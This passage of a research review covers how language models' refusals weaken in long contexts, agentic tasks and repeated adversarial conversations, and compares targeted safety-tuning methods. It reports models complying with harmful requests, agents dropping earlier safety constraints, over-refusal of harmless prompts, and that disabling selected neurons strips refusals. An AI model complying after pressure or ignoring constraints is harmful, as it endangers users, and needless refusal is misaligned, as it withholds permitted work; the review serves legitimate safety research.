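The share of sentences the models flagged as harmful stayed close to the true share, even as they became worse at identifying which sentences were harmful. By contrast, when Llama-3 judged sentences one at a time, it flagged 71% of a hate-speech dataset in which only 38% were hateful. A longer context seems to have helped the models estimate how much harmful content to expect, while making it harder for them to locate it. Knowing the amount could be enough for an assistant that only needs to notice that something is wrong, but not for one that has to decide which part of a request to refuse.

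The models found explicit harm more easily than implied harm. Llama-3 did best with harmful sentences at the beginning of the list and worst with those at the end, whereas the guard models did well at both ends on prompts. The models were told to look for harm, so the study did not measure how often they would refuse without that instruction.

### Agents refuse more or less often

If dilution were the main influence on refusal, refusals should become rarer as the context grows. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, found that whether they do depends on the model. They gave four AI agents harmful tasks that required several tool calls, with up to 200,000 tokens of padding. In the main experiment, the padding was random tokens placed after the task description.

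| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks as padding grew | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fell slightly, then rose near its length limit | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested beyond |

For Grok 4 Fast at 200,000 tokens, the paper's abstract gives a rate of about 10%, while its results section gives half the original rate. By either figure, the model's rate moved in the opposite direction to GPT-4.1-nano's.

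Both changes involve more than safety. Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete even harmless tasks at that length, so the drop in refusals did not make it more useful to an attacker. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals in GPT-4.1-nano. An agent that has lost track of its task may respond that it can't help, and a judge could count that as a refusal.

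Both models' performance declined more slowly when the padding came before the task. The amount of padding was the same in either position, so its share of the input can't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that attention works less well across a large gap between the instructions and the reply. They also found that some agents refused only after making tool calls, when an early step may already have done harm. These late refusals became relatively more common in long contexts, especially in Grok 4 Fast.

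Newer work reports failures in tasks more natural than padding with random tokens. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports that an agent can stop following safety constraints from earlier in a session when it returns to a task, even when nobody is trying to mislead it. This happened in all seven models tested, at a rate of 11.5% in GPT-5.5. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) tested 13 models on adversarial tasks averaging 14.7 turns and found that failures could appear after several safe steps. Neither paper shows that lost attention caused the failures, although a forgotten constraint looks much like dilution.

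*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) measured attention in a reasoning model and found that, as harmless reasoning grew longer, certain layers and heads attended less to the harmful part of the prompt relative to the harmless part. Dilution alone would not cause this, because extra tokens take attention from both parts in the same proportion.

### Long conversations

A conversation can also become long because a user keeps asking for the same harmful thing. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested such conversations with GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-26B. A second copy of each model played a persistent user with one of two harmful aims, and Llama Guard 4 classified every reply. It rated 85–100% of first replies as safe, compared with 38–61% of sixth replies and 15–44% of fifty-first replies.

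These conversations are nearly the opposite of dilution, since the harmful aim is present throughout. The simulated user's messages generally became milder over time, but the assistant's replies kept getting less safe. Salmani and Lewis think that earlier concessions may make later ones more likely. They stress that their experiment doesn't isolate length as the cause, because repetition, accumulated messages and the model's own past replies all increased together.

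Using Llama Guard 4 as the judge adds some uncertainty. In the *LongGuard* tests, its unsafe recall fell from 56% to 7% as harmless filler grew. If it also missed unsafe replies late in these conversations, the real decline was steeper. But the hostile messages around a reply could have made it flag safe replies. The study tested only two harmful aims and used one automated judge, so it shows that safety can decline a great deal over a long conversation, but not how often this happens.

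### Harm that the model has to infer

The clearest evidence that lost attention can't explain everything comes from requests that a model has to infer. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) compared harmful requests stated outright in a text with requests whose aim became clear only when a model combined several passages. They tested 15 models on 100 requests, with no filler or with the passages spread through long extracts from books. The table gives the average share of safe replies, counting anything short of full compliance as safe.

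| Context length | Request stated outright | Aim has to be inferred |
|---|---|---|
| No filler | 100% | 55% |
| 16,000 tokens | 96% | 43% |
| 64,000 tokens | 95% | 42% |

With no filler, safety was 45 points lower when the model had to infer the harmful request than when the request was stated. Adding 64,000 tokens of filler lowered safety by another 13 points for inferred requests and by 5 for stated ones. Dilution may contribute to those smaller losses, but it can't have caused the 45-point drop.

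To test whether the unsafe responses came from a failure to connect the passages, Fu and colleagues built harmless versions with the same structure. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-OSS-20B worked out the harmless aim in 95% to 100% of cases, depending on the kind of inference, but responded safely to only 40% to 53% of the harmful versions. Gemini 3 Flash also worked out the harmless aim in 95% to 100% of cases, but responded safely to only 2% to 14% of the harmful versions. The passages made up a similarly small share of the text in both versions, so dilution had not stopped the models from finding and combining them.

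Dilution could still weaken the heads that respond to harm without weakening those that retrieve facts, but the team did not measure attention. The safety scores for stated requests are also somewhat inflated, because a model that never finds the request counts as safe. GPT-OSS-20B missed a quarter of the harmless stated requests at 64,000 tokens. Contrary to the general pattern, Gemini 3 Flash's safe replies to stated requests fell from 100% to 55%.

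More reasoning made replies safer. For inferred requests at 64,000 tokens, GPT-OSS-120B's share of safe replies rose from 12% at low reasoning effort to 40% at medium and 63% at high. The written reasoning of the smaller GPT-OSS-20B suggests why. At 16,000 tokens, the share of replies whose reasoning combined the passages without identifying the result as harmful fell from 73% at low effort to 13% at high effort. The share that noted the risk but complied anyway fell from 20% to 10%.

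On this evidence, the models often had the information they needed but failed to recognise the harmful aim it implied. The written reasoning may not show everything the network represents, since Weng and colleagues found that harmfulness remains readable inside a network partway through its reasoning. Still, restoring attention to individual passages would not be enough if none of them states the harmful aim.

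Safety training helped too, but it increased over-refusal. Fu and colleagues tested two safety-tuned versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. Safe replies to inferred requests rose from 34% to 82% in one version and 55% in the other, while over-refusal rose from 1.6% to 41% and 36%, respectively.

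## Training only the safety neurons

Ordinary safety training can change much more than developers intend, as when a small reasoning model became safer but began to refuse around 40% of harmless prompts. Targeted tuning tries to limit such side effects by updating only the neurons that seem responsible for safety. Researchers select a set of neurons, freeze all the other weights, and train on harmful requests paired with refusals, often mixed with harmless requests and helpful answers. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss and $\eta$ the learning rate, each step changes weight $\theta_i$ as follows:

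$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\, m_i \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_i}.$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if the weight belongs to a selected neuron and 0 if it doesn't. Full fine-tuning sets every $m_i$ to 1.

In published results, training only the safety neurons often reduces harmful compliance to a few per cent. But one study also tried training randomly chosen neurons instead, and this produced most of the same improvement.

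### What a fair test compares

A model may become safer after targeted tuning because of the training data, because few weights changed, or because the researchers chose the right neurons. To tell these explanations apart, researchers also need two comparison runs on the same data, one that trains the whole model and one that trains an equal number of random neurons in the same layers.

Another useful comparison is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the standard cheap way to fine-tune a large model. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product it adds to the original:

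$$W' = W + \gamma AB,$$

where $\gamma$ is a scaling factor. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million weights. If $A$ has 8 columns and $B$ has 8 rows (a "rank" of 8), LoRA trains only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Every neuron connected to the matrix can still change, but all the changes have to be combinations of the same eight patterns. LoRA therefore limits how complicated the update can be, while targeted tuning limits where it happens.

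### SN-Tune: fifty refusals

Zhao and colleagues use "neuron" for a single row or column of any weight matrix in an attention or MLP layer. They measure a neuron's importance for a prompt $x$ by how far the layer's output $h$ moves when they remove neuron $n$:

$$I_n(x) = \big\lVert h_{\setminus n}(x) - h(x) \big\rVert_2.$$

A safety neuron is one whose importance exceeds a threshold on every harmful prompt in a collection. Adding prompts makes this test stricter. In Llama-3-8B, 8,912 neurons passed with 10 prompts, 2,329 with 200, and 2,314 with 800.

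The rule uses no harmless prompts, so it could select a neuron that helps the model read any English sentence. But the selected neurons matter for refusal. Disabling them raised average harmful compliance in Llama-2-7B-Chat from 4% to 87%, while disabling as many random neurons raised it only to 6%. Disabling the selected neurons lowered scores on MMLU and GSM8K by less than two points on average. In Llama 2, 77% of these neurons were in attention layers, which Chen and colleagues' search for safety neurons did not cover.

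The researchers' training method, SN-Tune, updates these neurons using 50 documents in which a model refuses a harmful question. It makes one pass through the documents, which takes two to four minutes. The table gives compliance averaged over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak. Circuit Breaker, an earlier method, trains LoRA modules to disrupt the internal activity behind harmful replies.

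| Model | Before | SN-Tune | Circuit Breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 93.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 65.5% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 70.8% | 4.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, base | 98.8% | 5.3% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 100% | 13.5% | 92.5% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 100% | 13.8% | 87.5% |

Scores on three ability benchmarks mostly stayed level or rose. Llama-3's GSM8K score rose from 63.2% to 69.6%, which is odd because training on refusals shouldn't improve mathematics. The untuned model scored 75.9% in another of the paper's experiments, so the increase may come from how the researchers ran the test.

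Zhao and colleagues disabled random neurons but never trained them, and they didn't try full fine-tuning or ordinary LoRA on the 50 documents. Training on a few refusals is often enough to make a whole model refuse, so the data alone might explain most of the improvement. They also didn't measure over-refusal, although the training data contained only refusals. Some of their jailbreaks were optimised, but they don't say whether they re-optimised them against the edited models.

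Training only a few neurons can still damage the rest of a model's behaviour. When the researchers trained the Llama-2 base model for ten passes instead of one, both its harmful compliance and its ability score fell to zero. After three passes at a tenth of the usual learning rate, its ability score fell from 29.8 to 6.8. A model that refused every question, including the exam questions, would get scores like these.

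The safety gains also faded when the model was trained further on GSM8K. This training raised the original Mistral model's compliance with direct harmful requests from 36% to 79%, and the SN-Tune version's from zero to 72%. A variant called RSN-Tune, which skips neurons that are also important for ordinary Wikipedia text, limited compliance to 41% after the same training. The researchers say they couldn't do better because skipping those neurons left too few safety neurons. Many of the neurons that SN-Tune trains therefore seem to have general functions too.

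### NeST: one update for a group of neurons

In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) select neurons by comparing harmful and harmless prompts. They treat the gate and up halves of each MLP neuron as separate units, so the method can select one without the other. They record each unit's highest activation on any token of a prompt, then train a linear probe in each layer to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. They select a unit if its weight in the probe is positive and more than three standard deviations above the layer's average.

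The next step groups units that respond to similar prompts. All units in a group share one trainable vector, which NeST adds to their input weights:

$$w_i' = w_i + u_{c(i)},$$

where $w_i$ holds the original input weights of unit $i$ and $u_{c(i)}$ is the vector for its group. Suppose a layer has 60 selected units that each read a residual stream of 3,072 numbers. Separate updates would require 184,320 trainable numbers, but with four groups NeST needs only 12,288. In Llama-3.2-1B, units in the same group received similar training signals while units in different groups received largely unrelated ones, which supports sharing updates within groups.

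After training, the researchers permanently add the vectors to the original weights, so the model is the same size as the original and runs at the same speed.

The training set had 20,000 examples, half of them direct harmful requests with refusals and half reasoning questions with helpful answers. Full fine-tuning and LoRA used the same examples. The test prompts were jailbreaks, which the training data did not include. Two guard models, Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3, judged the replies. The table averages the results over ten text models with about 1 to 15 billion parameters.

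| Method | Weights trained | WildJailbreak, Qwen3Guard | WildJailbreak, Llama Guard 3 | JailBreakV-28k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44.5% | 17.0% | 38.7% |
| Full fine-tuning | 7,617 million | 1.0% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 4.1 million | 7.6% | 4.4% | 5.0% |
| SN-Tune | 116 million | 50.4% | 11.2% | 33.2% |
| NeST | 0.4 million | 1.1% | 3.9% | 1.5% |

Full fine-tuning did as well as NeST, so the data were enough to produce the whole safety gain without selecting neurons. NeST achieved nearly the same result while training about 0.005% as many weights.

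NeST's advantage over LoRA depends on which model judges the attacks. With Qwen3Guard as the judge, NeST had the lower attack success rate in all ten models. With Llama Guard 3, LoRA had the lower rate in four of them, and the two methods' averages were only half a percentage point apart. For NeST's version of Qwen3-4B, the attack success rate was 0% with Qwen3Guard and 11% with Llama Guard 3.

LoRA also seemed to be at a disadvantage because it ran at rank 1, the most restrictive setting. NeST's update is a kind of LoRA in which the grouping fixes one of the two matrices and training learns the other, so its rank can be as high as the number of groups. But a version of NeST with a single group, and therefore rank 1, still achieved 1.5% on WildJailbreak with Qwen3Guard, so the extra rank explains little of NeST's lead there. The training settings might explain more, since both methods used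 the same ones and LoRA may have needed different ones.

SN-Tune's poor result is harder to interpret. Models tuned with it had a higher attack success rate on WildJailbreak than the untuned models, whereas Zhao and colleagues reported rates of 2% to 5% for instruction-tuned models. Behrouzi and colleagues used different jailbreaks and mostly different models, and they don't specify what data they used for SN-Tune. SN-Tune's rule for selecting neurons may also have behaved differently, since it picked about 16% of all the weights in Phi-4-mini. The comparison shows that SN-Tune's original results may not carry over to new conditions, but it doesn't show that NeST's neurons are the better choice.

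### NeST's neurons and side effects

Behrouzi and colleagues did not train a random set of neurons, which is the most important missing comparison. They also didn't disable the selected neurons to see whether refusals fell. The probe shows only that these neurons respond differently to dangerous requests and academic reasoning questions, which also differ in subject and style. Changing the probe's random seed gave sets with an average overlap of 77%, so the selection is fairly repeatable, but that isn't evidence of a causal role.

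Selecting units more strictly made the training less effective. Raising the cut-off from three to four standard deviations increased the attack success rate from 1.1% to 3.7%, while lowering it to two reduced the rate to 0.5%, so units with weaker probe scores were evidently still useful to train. Giving every selected unit its own update reduced the rate to 0.3%, but required training 5.3 million weights instead of 0.4 million.

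NeST lowered average accuracy on tests of general ability by 0.9 points on GSM8K, 3.7 on MMLU and 4.9 on ARC, a set of school science questions. The researchers call these changes minor. They don't give ability scores for full fine-tuning or LoRA, so we can't tell whether NeST does less damage than those methods, which would be the main reason to prefer a targeted method.

The reported over-refusal rate is only 0.9%, but the 500 harmless prompts used to measure it came from the same collection of reasoning questions as the harmless training examples. A model that refused every question about knives or poisons could still do well on this test. XSTest, whose harmless prompts look dangerous, would have been much more informative.

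The researchers tried one attack that adapts to the edited model, an automated search that rewrites prompts based on the model's replies. It succeeded on 0.78% of 20,000 attempts against the original Phi-4 and 0.03% after NeST. Because the attack rarely worked on the original model, the drop is weak evidence of robustness. The researchers did not test attackers with access to the model's weights.

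NeST may be most practical when developers adapt one model for many purposes. Across ten versions adapted for uses such as medicine, finance and mathematics, the average attack success rate had risen from 44.5% to 53.8%. The researchers reused the neuron groups they had found in the original models and trained new updates, which lowered the rate to 0.8%. They don't report whether the adapted models kept their specialist skills.

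### Random neurons learn almost as well

Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran the missing control on models that accept both images and text. In *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, they tuned three models, each with 8 to 11 billion parameters, on harmful requests in ten languages.

The method scores an MLP neuron by multiplying its average activation by the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream. In each layer, it selects the neurons that score in the top 3% on harmful inputs but not in the top 3% on harmless ones. It trains these neurons with rank-8 LoRA, blocking updates to the adapter rows that belong to other neurons. The number of trained parameters is about 0.03% of the model's parameter count, compared with 0.11% for ordinary LoRA.

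The researchers then trained an equal proportion of random neurons in the same layers of Qwen3-VL-8B:

| What they trained | Attack success, harm mainly in the image | Attack success, harm mainly in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.7% | 19.6% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 7.2% | 6.9% |
| Random neurons, same layers | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| Selected neurons | 6.2% | 5.5% |

Training random neurons achieved 94% of the improvement for images and 87% for text. It also came within half a point of ordinary LoRA, which could change every MLP neuron. These results suggest that other neurons can replace the selected ones quite well, although Shi and colleagues call the selected neurons "irreplaceable" targets.

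The choice of neurons may still have helped a little. With about 2,500 test prompts in each column, the gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 points are probably larger than sampling error. But each figure seems to come from a single training run, and the automated judge disagreed with human labels on 7% of the replies that people checked.

Disabling neurons gave a very different result from training them. Disabling the selected neurons raised attack success from 31% to 51% for images and from 20% to 58% for text. Disabling random neurons instead lowered it to 26% for images and raised it only to 21% for text. The model's existing refusals therefore depend on the selected neurons, even though training can improve safety largely without changing them. So an ablation experiment, such as the one Zhao and colleagues ran, can't show which neurons are best to train.

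Shi and colleagues also tested the side effects more thoroughly. The tuned Qwen model refused 2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, up from zero, and 7.3% of harmless questions about images, up from 6.8%. It refused none of the multilingual mathematics questions.

In LLaVA-OneVision, ordinary LoRA lowered the score on MM-Vet, a test of image understanding, from 47.1 to 30.0, while targeted tuning raised it to 51.0. In Llama-3.2-Vision, the score fell from 55.2 to 46.8 with LoRA and to 54.0 with targeted tuning. These results are the strongest evidence here that restricting an update protects other abilities. However, the researchers trained random neurons only in Qwen, where even ordinary LoRA did no damage, so training random neurons might have protected the other two models just as well.

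The tuned Qwen model also resisted three kinds of attack that were not in its training data. Attack success fell from 10.4% to 0.3% for optimised text, from 11.7% to 0.2% for optimised images, and from 12.7% to 4.0% for attacks that combine the two. The researchers used these attacks as test sets and don't describe optimising new ones against the tuned model.

### Neurons from another language

If the exact choice of neurons matters little, neurons selected in one language should work in another. Shi and colleagues found that training neurons selected in German or Chinese improved safety in French and Spanish, sometimes more than training neurons selected in those languages did. Neurons selected in German worked better than those selected in Chinese, which suggests that the choice still matters somewhat.

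*Who Transfers Safety?* reports that training only the safety neurons shared between languages outperformed existing methods, with significant gains in languages with less training data. Suppressing these shared neurons made the model less safe in several of those languages at once. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that two languages typically shared less than 30% of their safety neurons, and concluded that safety doesn't transfer between languages.

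The disagreement is partly about the rules for selecting neurons. The random-neuron result is another reason to doubt Zhao and colleagues' inference, because a model may be able to learn safe behaviour in a new language through neurons that previously had no special role in refusal.

### Data, size or location

None of the three studies that give detailed results made all the comparisons needed to separate the possible explanations:

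| | Zhao and colleagues | Behrouzi and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weights trained | 0.1–0.5% | About 0.005% | About 0.03% |
| Full fine-tuning on the same data | No | Yes | No |
| Ordinary LoRA on the same data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training random neurons in the same layers | No | No | Yes, in one model |
| Over-refusal on dangerous-looking prompts | No | No | Yes |
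| Attack adapted to the edited model | Not stated | One, using prompts only | Not reported |

Most of the fall in harmful compliance seems to come from the training data. Researchers also got large improvements from full fine-tuning, LoRA and training random neurons on the same examples. In one model, the measured benefit of choosing particular neurons was less than two percentage points. Restricting the update may help preserve general ability, as it did in two of the three vision-language models.

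Random neurons can learn to refuse partly because many small pushes in the same direction add up. Suppose 10,000 neurons each add a vector of length 1 to a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, and the vectors point in random directions. Each vector's component along the refusal direction has an average size of about 0.0125, and may point towards refusal or away from it. If training raises the activation of the neurons that point towards refusal by 0.1 and lowers that of the others by 0.1, the total push towards refusal is 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.0125 = 12.5. The changes in the remaining 4,095 directions mostly cancel out, leaving a combined length of about 10 spread across them.

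The neurons would also have to produce this push only on harmful prompts. Both NeST and the masked version of LoRA train a neuron's input weights, so they can make it respond to harmful prompts even if it didn't before. Chen and colleagues' classifier experiment suggested that the information needed for this is widely available in the network. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* found that ordinary preference training can also work through many small changes.

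This explanation is plausible but not established. If it is right, the choice of neurons should matter more when fewer are trained, because training a few dozen random neurons could change the model's behaviour only slightly. Researchers could test this by training selected and random sets of 50, 500 and 5,000 neurons and comparing the results.

### When the list goes out of date

NeST and the vision-language method both choose their neurons before training and keep the list fixed. *NeuronGuard* (2026) argues that such a list quickly goes out of date, because training changes how the model represents harmful and harmless prompts. Its method therefore reselects the neurons at regular intervals.

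NeuronGuard also reverses SN-Tune's use of the list by suppressing the most important safety neurons during training, so that other neurons learn to take over their function. *Mask2Shield* (2026) takes a similar approach, selecting neurons with two scores from an earlier method, SafeNeuron. One score measures how clearly a neuron's activity separates harmful from harmless prompts, and the other measures the size and direction of the average change in that activity. Mask2Shield switches off the selected neurons while the model trains on harmful requests, so the remaining ones have to produce the refusal. To limit side effects, it also trains the complete network to preserve its answers to harmless prompts.

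Methods of this kind also need a test that updates the list of safety neurons, because training may make previously unimportant neurons essential. *No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026) describes such a test for Qwen2.5-7B. After each round of removing refusal neurons, the researchers searched for the neurons that had taken over and removed those too. They report that the trained model continued to refuse by using new neurons.

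## Training only a refusal circuit

A ranked list of safety neurons can leave out parts of the network that those neurons depend on. Researchers looking for a refusal circuit therefore use a harder test, where the parts they select must produce refusals together while the other candidate parts are turned off.

Three projects from 2026 trained only the circuit they had found. In one of them, training the circuit clearly beat training random neurons, which is a better result than tuning lists of safety neurons has given. But training random neurons still produced most of the improvement, and it is doubtful that these circuits help recognise harm.

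### How a circuit differs from a list of neurons

In the earlier toy model, either head A or head B was enough to activate neuron C, which made the model refuse. Switching off parts one at a time identifies only C, but C can't produce a refusal alone because it needs A or B to activate it. A and C together can produce a refusal, so they form a circuit, as do B and C.

A full description of a circuit also includes the connections between its parts. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) ranked about 261,000 connections by their influence on refusal. The model normally refused 93.8% of 64 harmful prompts, and removing the refusal direction lowered this to 6.3%. Restoring the normal signal in the top 3,000 connections brought refusals back to 95.3%. With those connections disabled, the model refused 20.3% of the prompts, whereas disabling random sets of connections as a control hardly changed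 the log-odds of a refusal. The top 3,000 connections therefore passed tests of both sufficiency and necessity.

The three training projects look for neurons, output channels or heads, and don't trace individual connections.

### Learning which neurons to keep

*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) finds the circuit by training a mask, which has one yes-or-no switch for each neuron, while the model's weights stay frozen. The technique predates its use on refusal. *NeuroSurgeon* (2023) is a software library that learns masks over weights or neurons for any chosen task.

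A neuron here is one row of an MLP layer's gate, up or down matrix. The down matrix projects the layer's activations back to the residual stream.

Training works by small adjustments, which an on-off switch doesn't allow. So each neuron $i$ has an adjustable score, which a sigmoid function turns into a soft value $\tilde m_i$ between 0 and 1. The neuron is on ($m_i = 1$) if $\tilde m_i$ exceeds 0.5 and off ($m_i = 0$) otherwise. If the soft value falls from 0.55 to 0.48, for example, the neuron goes from fully on to fully off. The model runs with only the hard switch $m_i$, but training adjusts the score as if the switch were the soft value.

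The mask $m$ splits the MLP neurons into a circuit and a remainder, $1-m$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(m) = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(m;\,D_{\text{refuse}}) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(1-m;\,D_{\text{comply}}) + \lambda \sum_{j}\frac{1}{d_j}\sum_{i \in j}\tilde m_i .$$

The term with $\alpha$ is small when the model, with all MLP neurons outside the circuit turned off, gives high probability to written refusals of harmful requests. The term with $\beta$ is small when the model, with the circuit turned off instead, gives high probability to compliant replies to the same requests. Without this term, the mask could keep every neuron that helps with refusal or with language in general. The term with $\lambda$ is the sparsity penalty. It adds up the average soft value in each weight matrix $j$, which has $d_j$ rows, so every neuron in the circuit increases the penalty. The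 constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set how much each term counts.

Yu and colleagues trained the mask on 100 harmful requests, then kept a fixed number of the highest-scoring neurons, all well above the threshold for being on. In Llama-3-8B, this gave 10,376 neurons out of roughly a million.

### Circuits in models without safety training

Base models already refuse some harmful requests, and Yu and colleagues wanted to know whether a circuit was responsible. They extracted one each from Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The Llama and Qwen models had no chat training, but they used the instruction-tuned version of Mistral because the base version didn't follow the prompt format reliably.

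Each circuit contained less than 1% of the model's parameters. On harmful requests from BeaverTails, the intact models refused 48% (Llama), 35% (Qwen) and 16% (Mistral). All three isolated circuits refused 100%, and the rest of each model refused none. The isolation test used only 50 prompts, so a true refusal rate of about 94% would also fit the result.

The search did not include attention. The isolation test keeps every attention layer on, along with the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. Based on the dimensions of Llama-3-8B, these layers and tables make up about 30% of its parameters. So the test shows that under 1% of the parameters can produce refusals when all of the attention layers and token tables are also active.

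The researchers also switched off the circuits and gave the models 159 requests from HarmBench. As a control, they switched off one random set of neurons per model, with as many neurons in each weight matrix as the circuit had.

| Model | Refusals: intact | Circuit off | Random neurons off | Compliance: intact | Circuit off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 55% | 0% | 38% | 48% | 91% | 49% |
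| Qwen-2.5-7B | 61% | 1% | 23% | 33% | 89% | 64% |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 36% | 1% | 42% | 42% | 88% | 35% |

Both measures changed greatly without the circuit. Since a guard model measured compliance by judging the content of the replies, this change shows that the circuits affect more than the wording of a refusal. In the control, removing random neurons had little effect on compliance in Llama and Mistral but nearly doubled it in Qwen, which suggests that part of the circuit's effect in Qwen comes from general damage.

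Work on much smaller models gives some support to the finding that base models already contain parts that can refuse. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) trained small models on copying tasks and then trained them to refuse one of the tasks. Refusal seemed to use the components that had mattered most for the task after pretraining. However, this suggests that the models reused general components rather than a refusal circuit that was there from the start.

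### A safety mechanism or a refusal generator

A safety mechanism should respond differently to "How do I make a bomb?" and "How do I make a cake?". A network that answers "I can't help with that" to both is only a refusal generator. Yu and colleagues tested the isolated circuits only on harmful requests, so their result doesn't show whether the circuits are a safety mechanism or a refusal generator.

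The training objective also doesn't distinguish a circuit that refuses only harmful requests from one that refuses everything. Every request used to train the mask was harmful, and the circuit had to refuse all of them. A circuit that refuses every prompt would score perfectly on the refusal term, and the other two terms wouldn't penalise it.

The circuit's 100% refusal rate is suspicious because Mistral itself refused only 16% of the requests. If the circuit faithfully copied how Mistral decides, it should have refused roughly the same 16%. The rest of the network may normally suppress the circuit, but masking may also have created a behaviour that the intact model doesn't have.

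Training a mask can create an ability instead of finding an existing mechanism. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) describes earlier work in which a mask alone brought an untrained network to 65.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, an image test where guessing gives 10%. The weights were random, so the ability came from choosing which ones to keep. *Break It Down* (2023) therefore includes a control that repeats the mask training on randomly initialised models. Yu and colleagues report no such control.

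A simpler check would be to train a mask that makes the isolated neurons answer every request with a cake recipe. If that also worked with 1% of the neurons, it would suggest that the method can produce a behaviour that has no dedicated circuit in the model, and the refusal result would be much weaker evidence of a refusal circuit.

The ablation results are stronger evidence than the isolation results because the model without the circuit also complied with new requests. Even so, comparing the circuit with random neurons is a weak test, because training selected the circuit so that the model would comply without it.

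### Why two extractions differ

When Yu and colleagues ran the extraction several times on the same version of Llama, the circuits overlapped by only 26% on average, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 41% of their neurons. The circuits overlapped far more than chance would predict, and far more than the LRP and IG rankings did, though the repeated extractions all used the same method.

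We would expect this from a model with many interchangeable parts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that even in small networks, where researchers can check every candidate, several circuits can reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Base models refuse harmful requests only some of the time, so a unique refusal circuit may be especially hard to find in them.

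Circuits with different neurons may also behave differently. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that different but defensible analysis choices produced circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. One way to check whether the refusal circuits are interchangeable would be to test them on harmless prompts.

Yu and colleagues then tracked the circuit in Llama during ordinary safety training. They started each search from the circuit in the previous checkpoint, and the overlap between neighbouring checkpoints fell from 98% to 78% over 20 checkpoints. The circuit from before training overlapped by about 60% with the circuits found after several steps. Yu and colleagues suggest that this drift explains the alignment tax, because training that changes the circuit also alters weights the model needs for other things.

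Some of the drift could come from the search itself, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how much the circuit changes when the search is repeated from the same starting point on an unchanged model. The link to the alignment tax is a hypothesis, which the researchers tested by training only the circuit.

### Safety Circuit Alignment

Safety Circuit Alignment extracts a circuit before safety training and then restricts training to it. It adds a LoRA update to each MLP weight matrix $W$, with a mask $M$ that zeroes the rows outside the circuit:

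$$W' = W + MBA.$$

The method uses the ordinary SFT or DPO loss. Yu and colleagues used nearly 5,000 refusals for SFT, and pairs of safe and harmful replies for DPO. Their baseline, which they call vanilla alignment, is LoRA on all attention and MLP layers, so they didn't compare the method with full fine-tuning.

The table averages their results over the three models. Attack success is the average for HarmBench and AdvBench. The "harmful lookalikes" are 200 harmful requests from XSTest, worded to resemble the harmless prompts used to measure over-refusal.

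| Training | Attack success | Over-refusal, XSTest | Compliance, harmful lookalikes | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 2.3% | 64.0% | 55.6% |
| SFT, ordinary LoRA | 5.2% | 18.3% | 40.3% | 52.3% |
| SFT, random neurons | 10.0% | 4.5% | not reported | 54.7% |
| SFT, SN-Tune's neurons | 2.6% | 51.3% | not reported | 43.6% |
| SFT, circuit | 2.9% | 4.7% | 53.5% | 54.9% |
| DPO, ordinary LoRA | 8.6% | 14.1% | 26.8% | 57.0% |
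| DPO, random neurons | 13.1% | 4.5% | not reported | 55.0% |
| DPO, circuit | 2.2% | 8.8% | 35.3% | 54.7% |

Compared with ordinary LoRA, training the circuit lowered attack success by 2.29 percentage points with SFT and 6.47 points with DPO. The relative reductions, 44% and 75%, look larger because ordinary LoRA had already removed most of the harmful compliance.

The SFT gain comes from Llama alone, where attack success was 14.7% with LoRA and 3.6% with circuit training. Attack success was higher with circuit training than with LoRA in Qwen (3.7% vs. 0.3%) and Mistral (1.6% vs. 0.6%). The circuit run for Llama used a batch four times the standard size and a checkpoint from after its performance had levelled off, so these settings may account for some of the difference. With DPO, circuit training did better than LoRA in Llama and Mistral and equally well in Qwen.

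Over-refusal averaged 6.7% across both kinds of training, compared with 16.2% for LoRA, a 58% reduction. LoRA was at a disadvantage in SFT because the training data contained refusals but no helpful answers to harmless requests.

After SFT on the circuit, Llama still complied with 62% of the harmful lookalikes, which are harmful requests that look innocent, compared with 64.5% before any safety training. It had learned to refuse plainly harmful requests but still let through most of the lookalikes. Its low over-refusal may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to comply with ambiguous requests.

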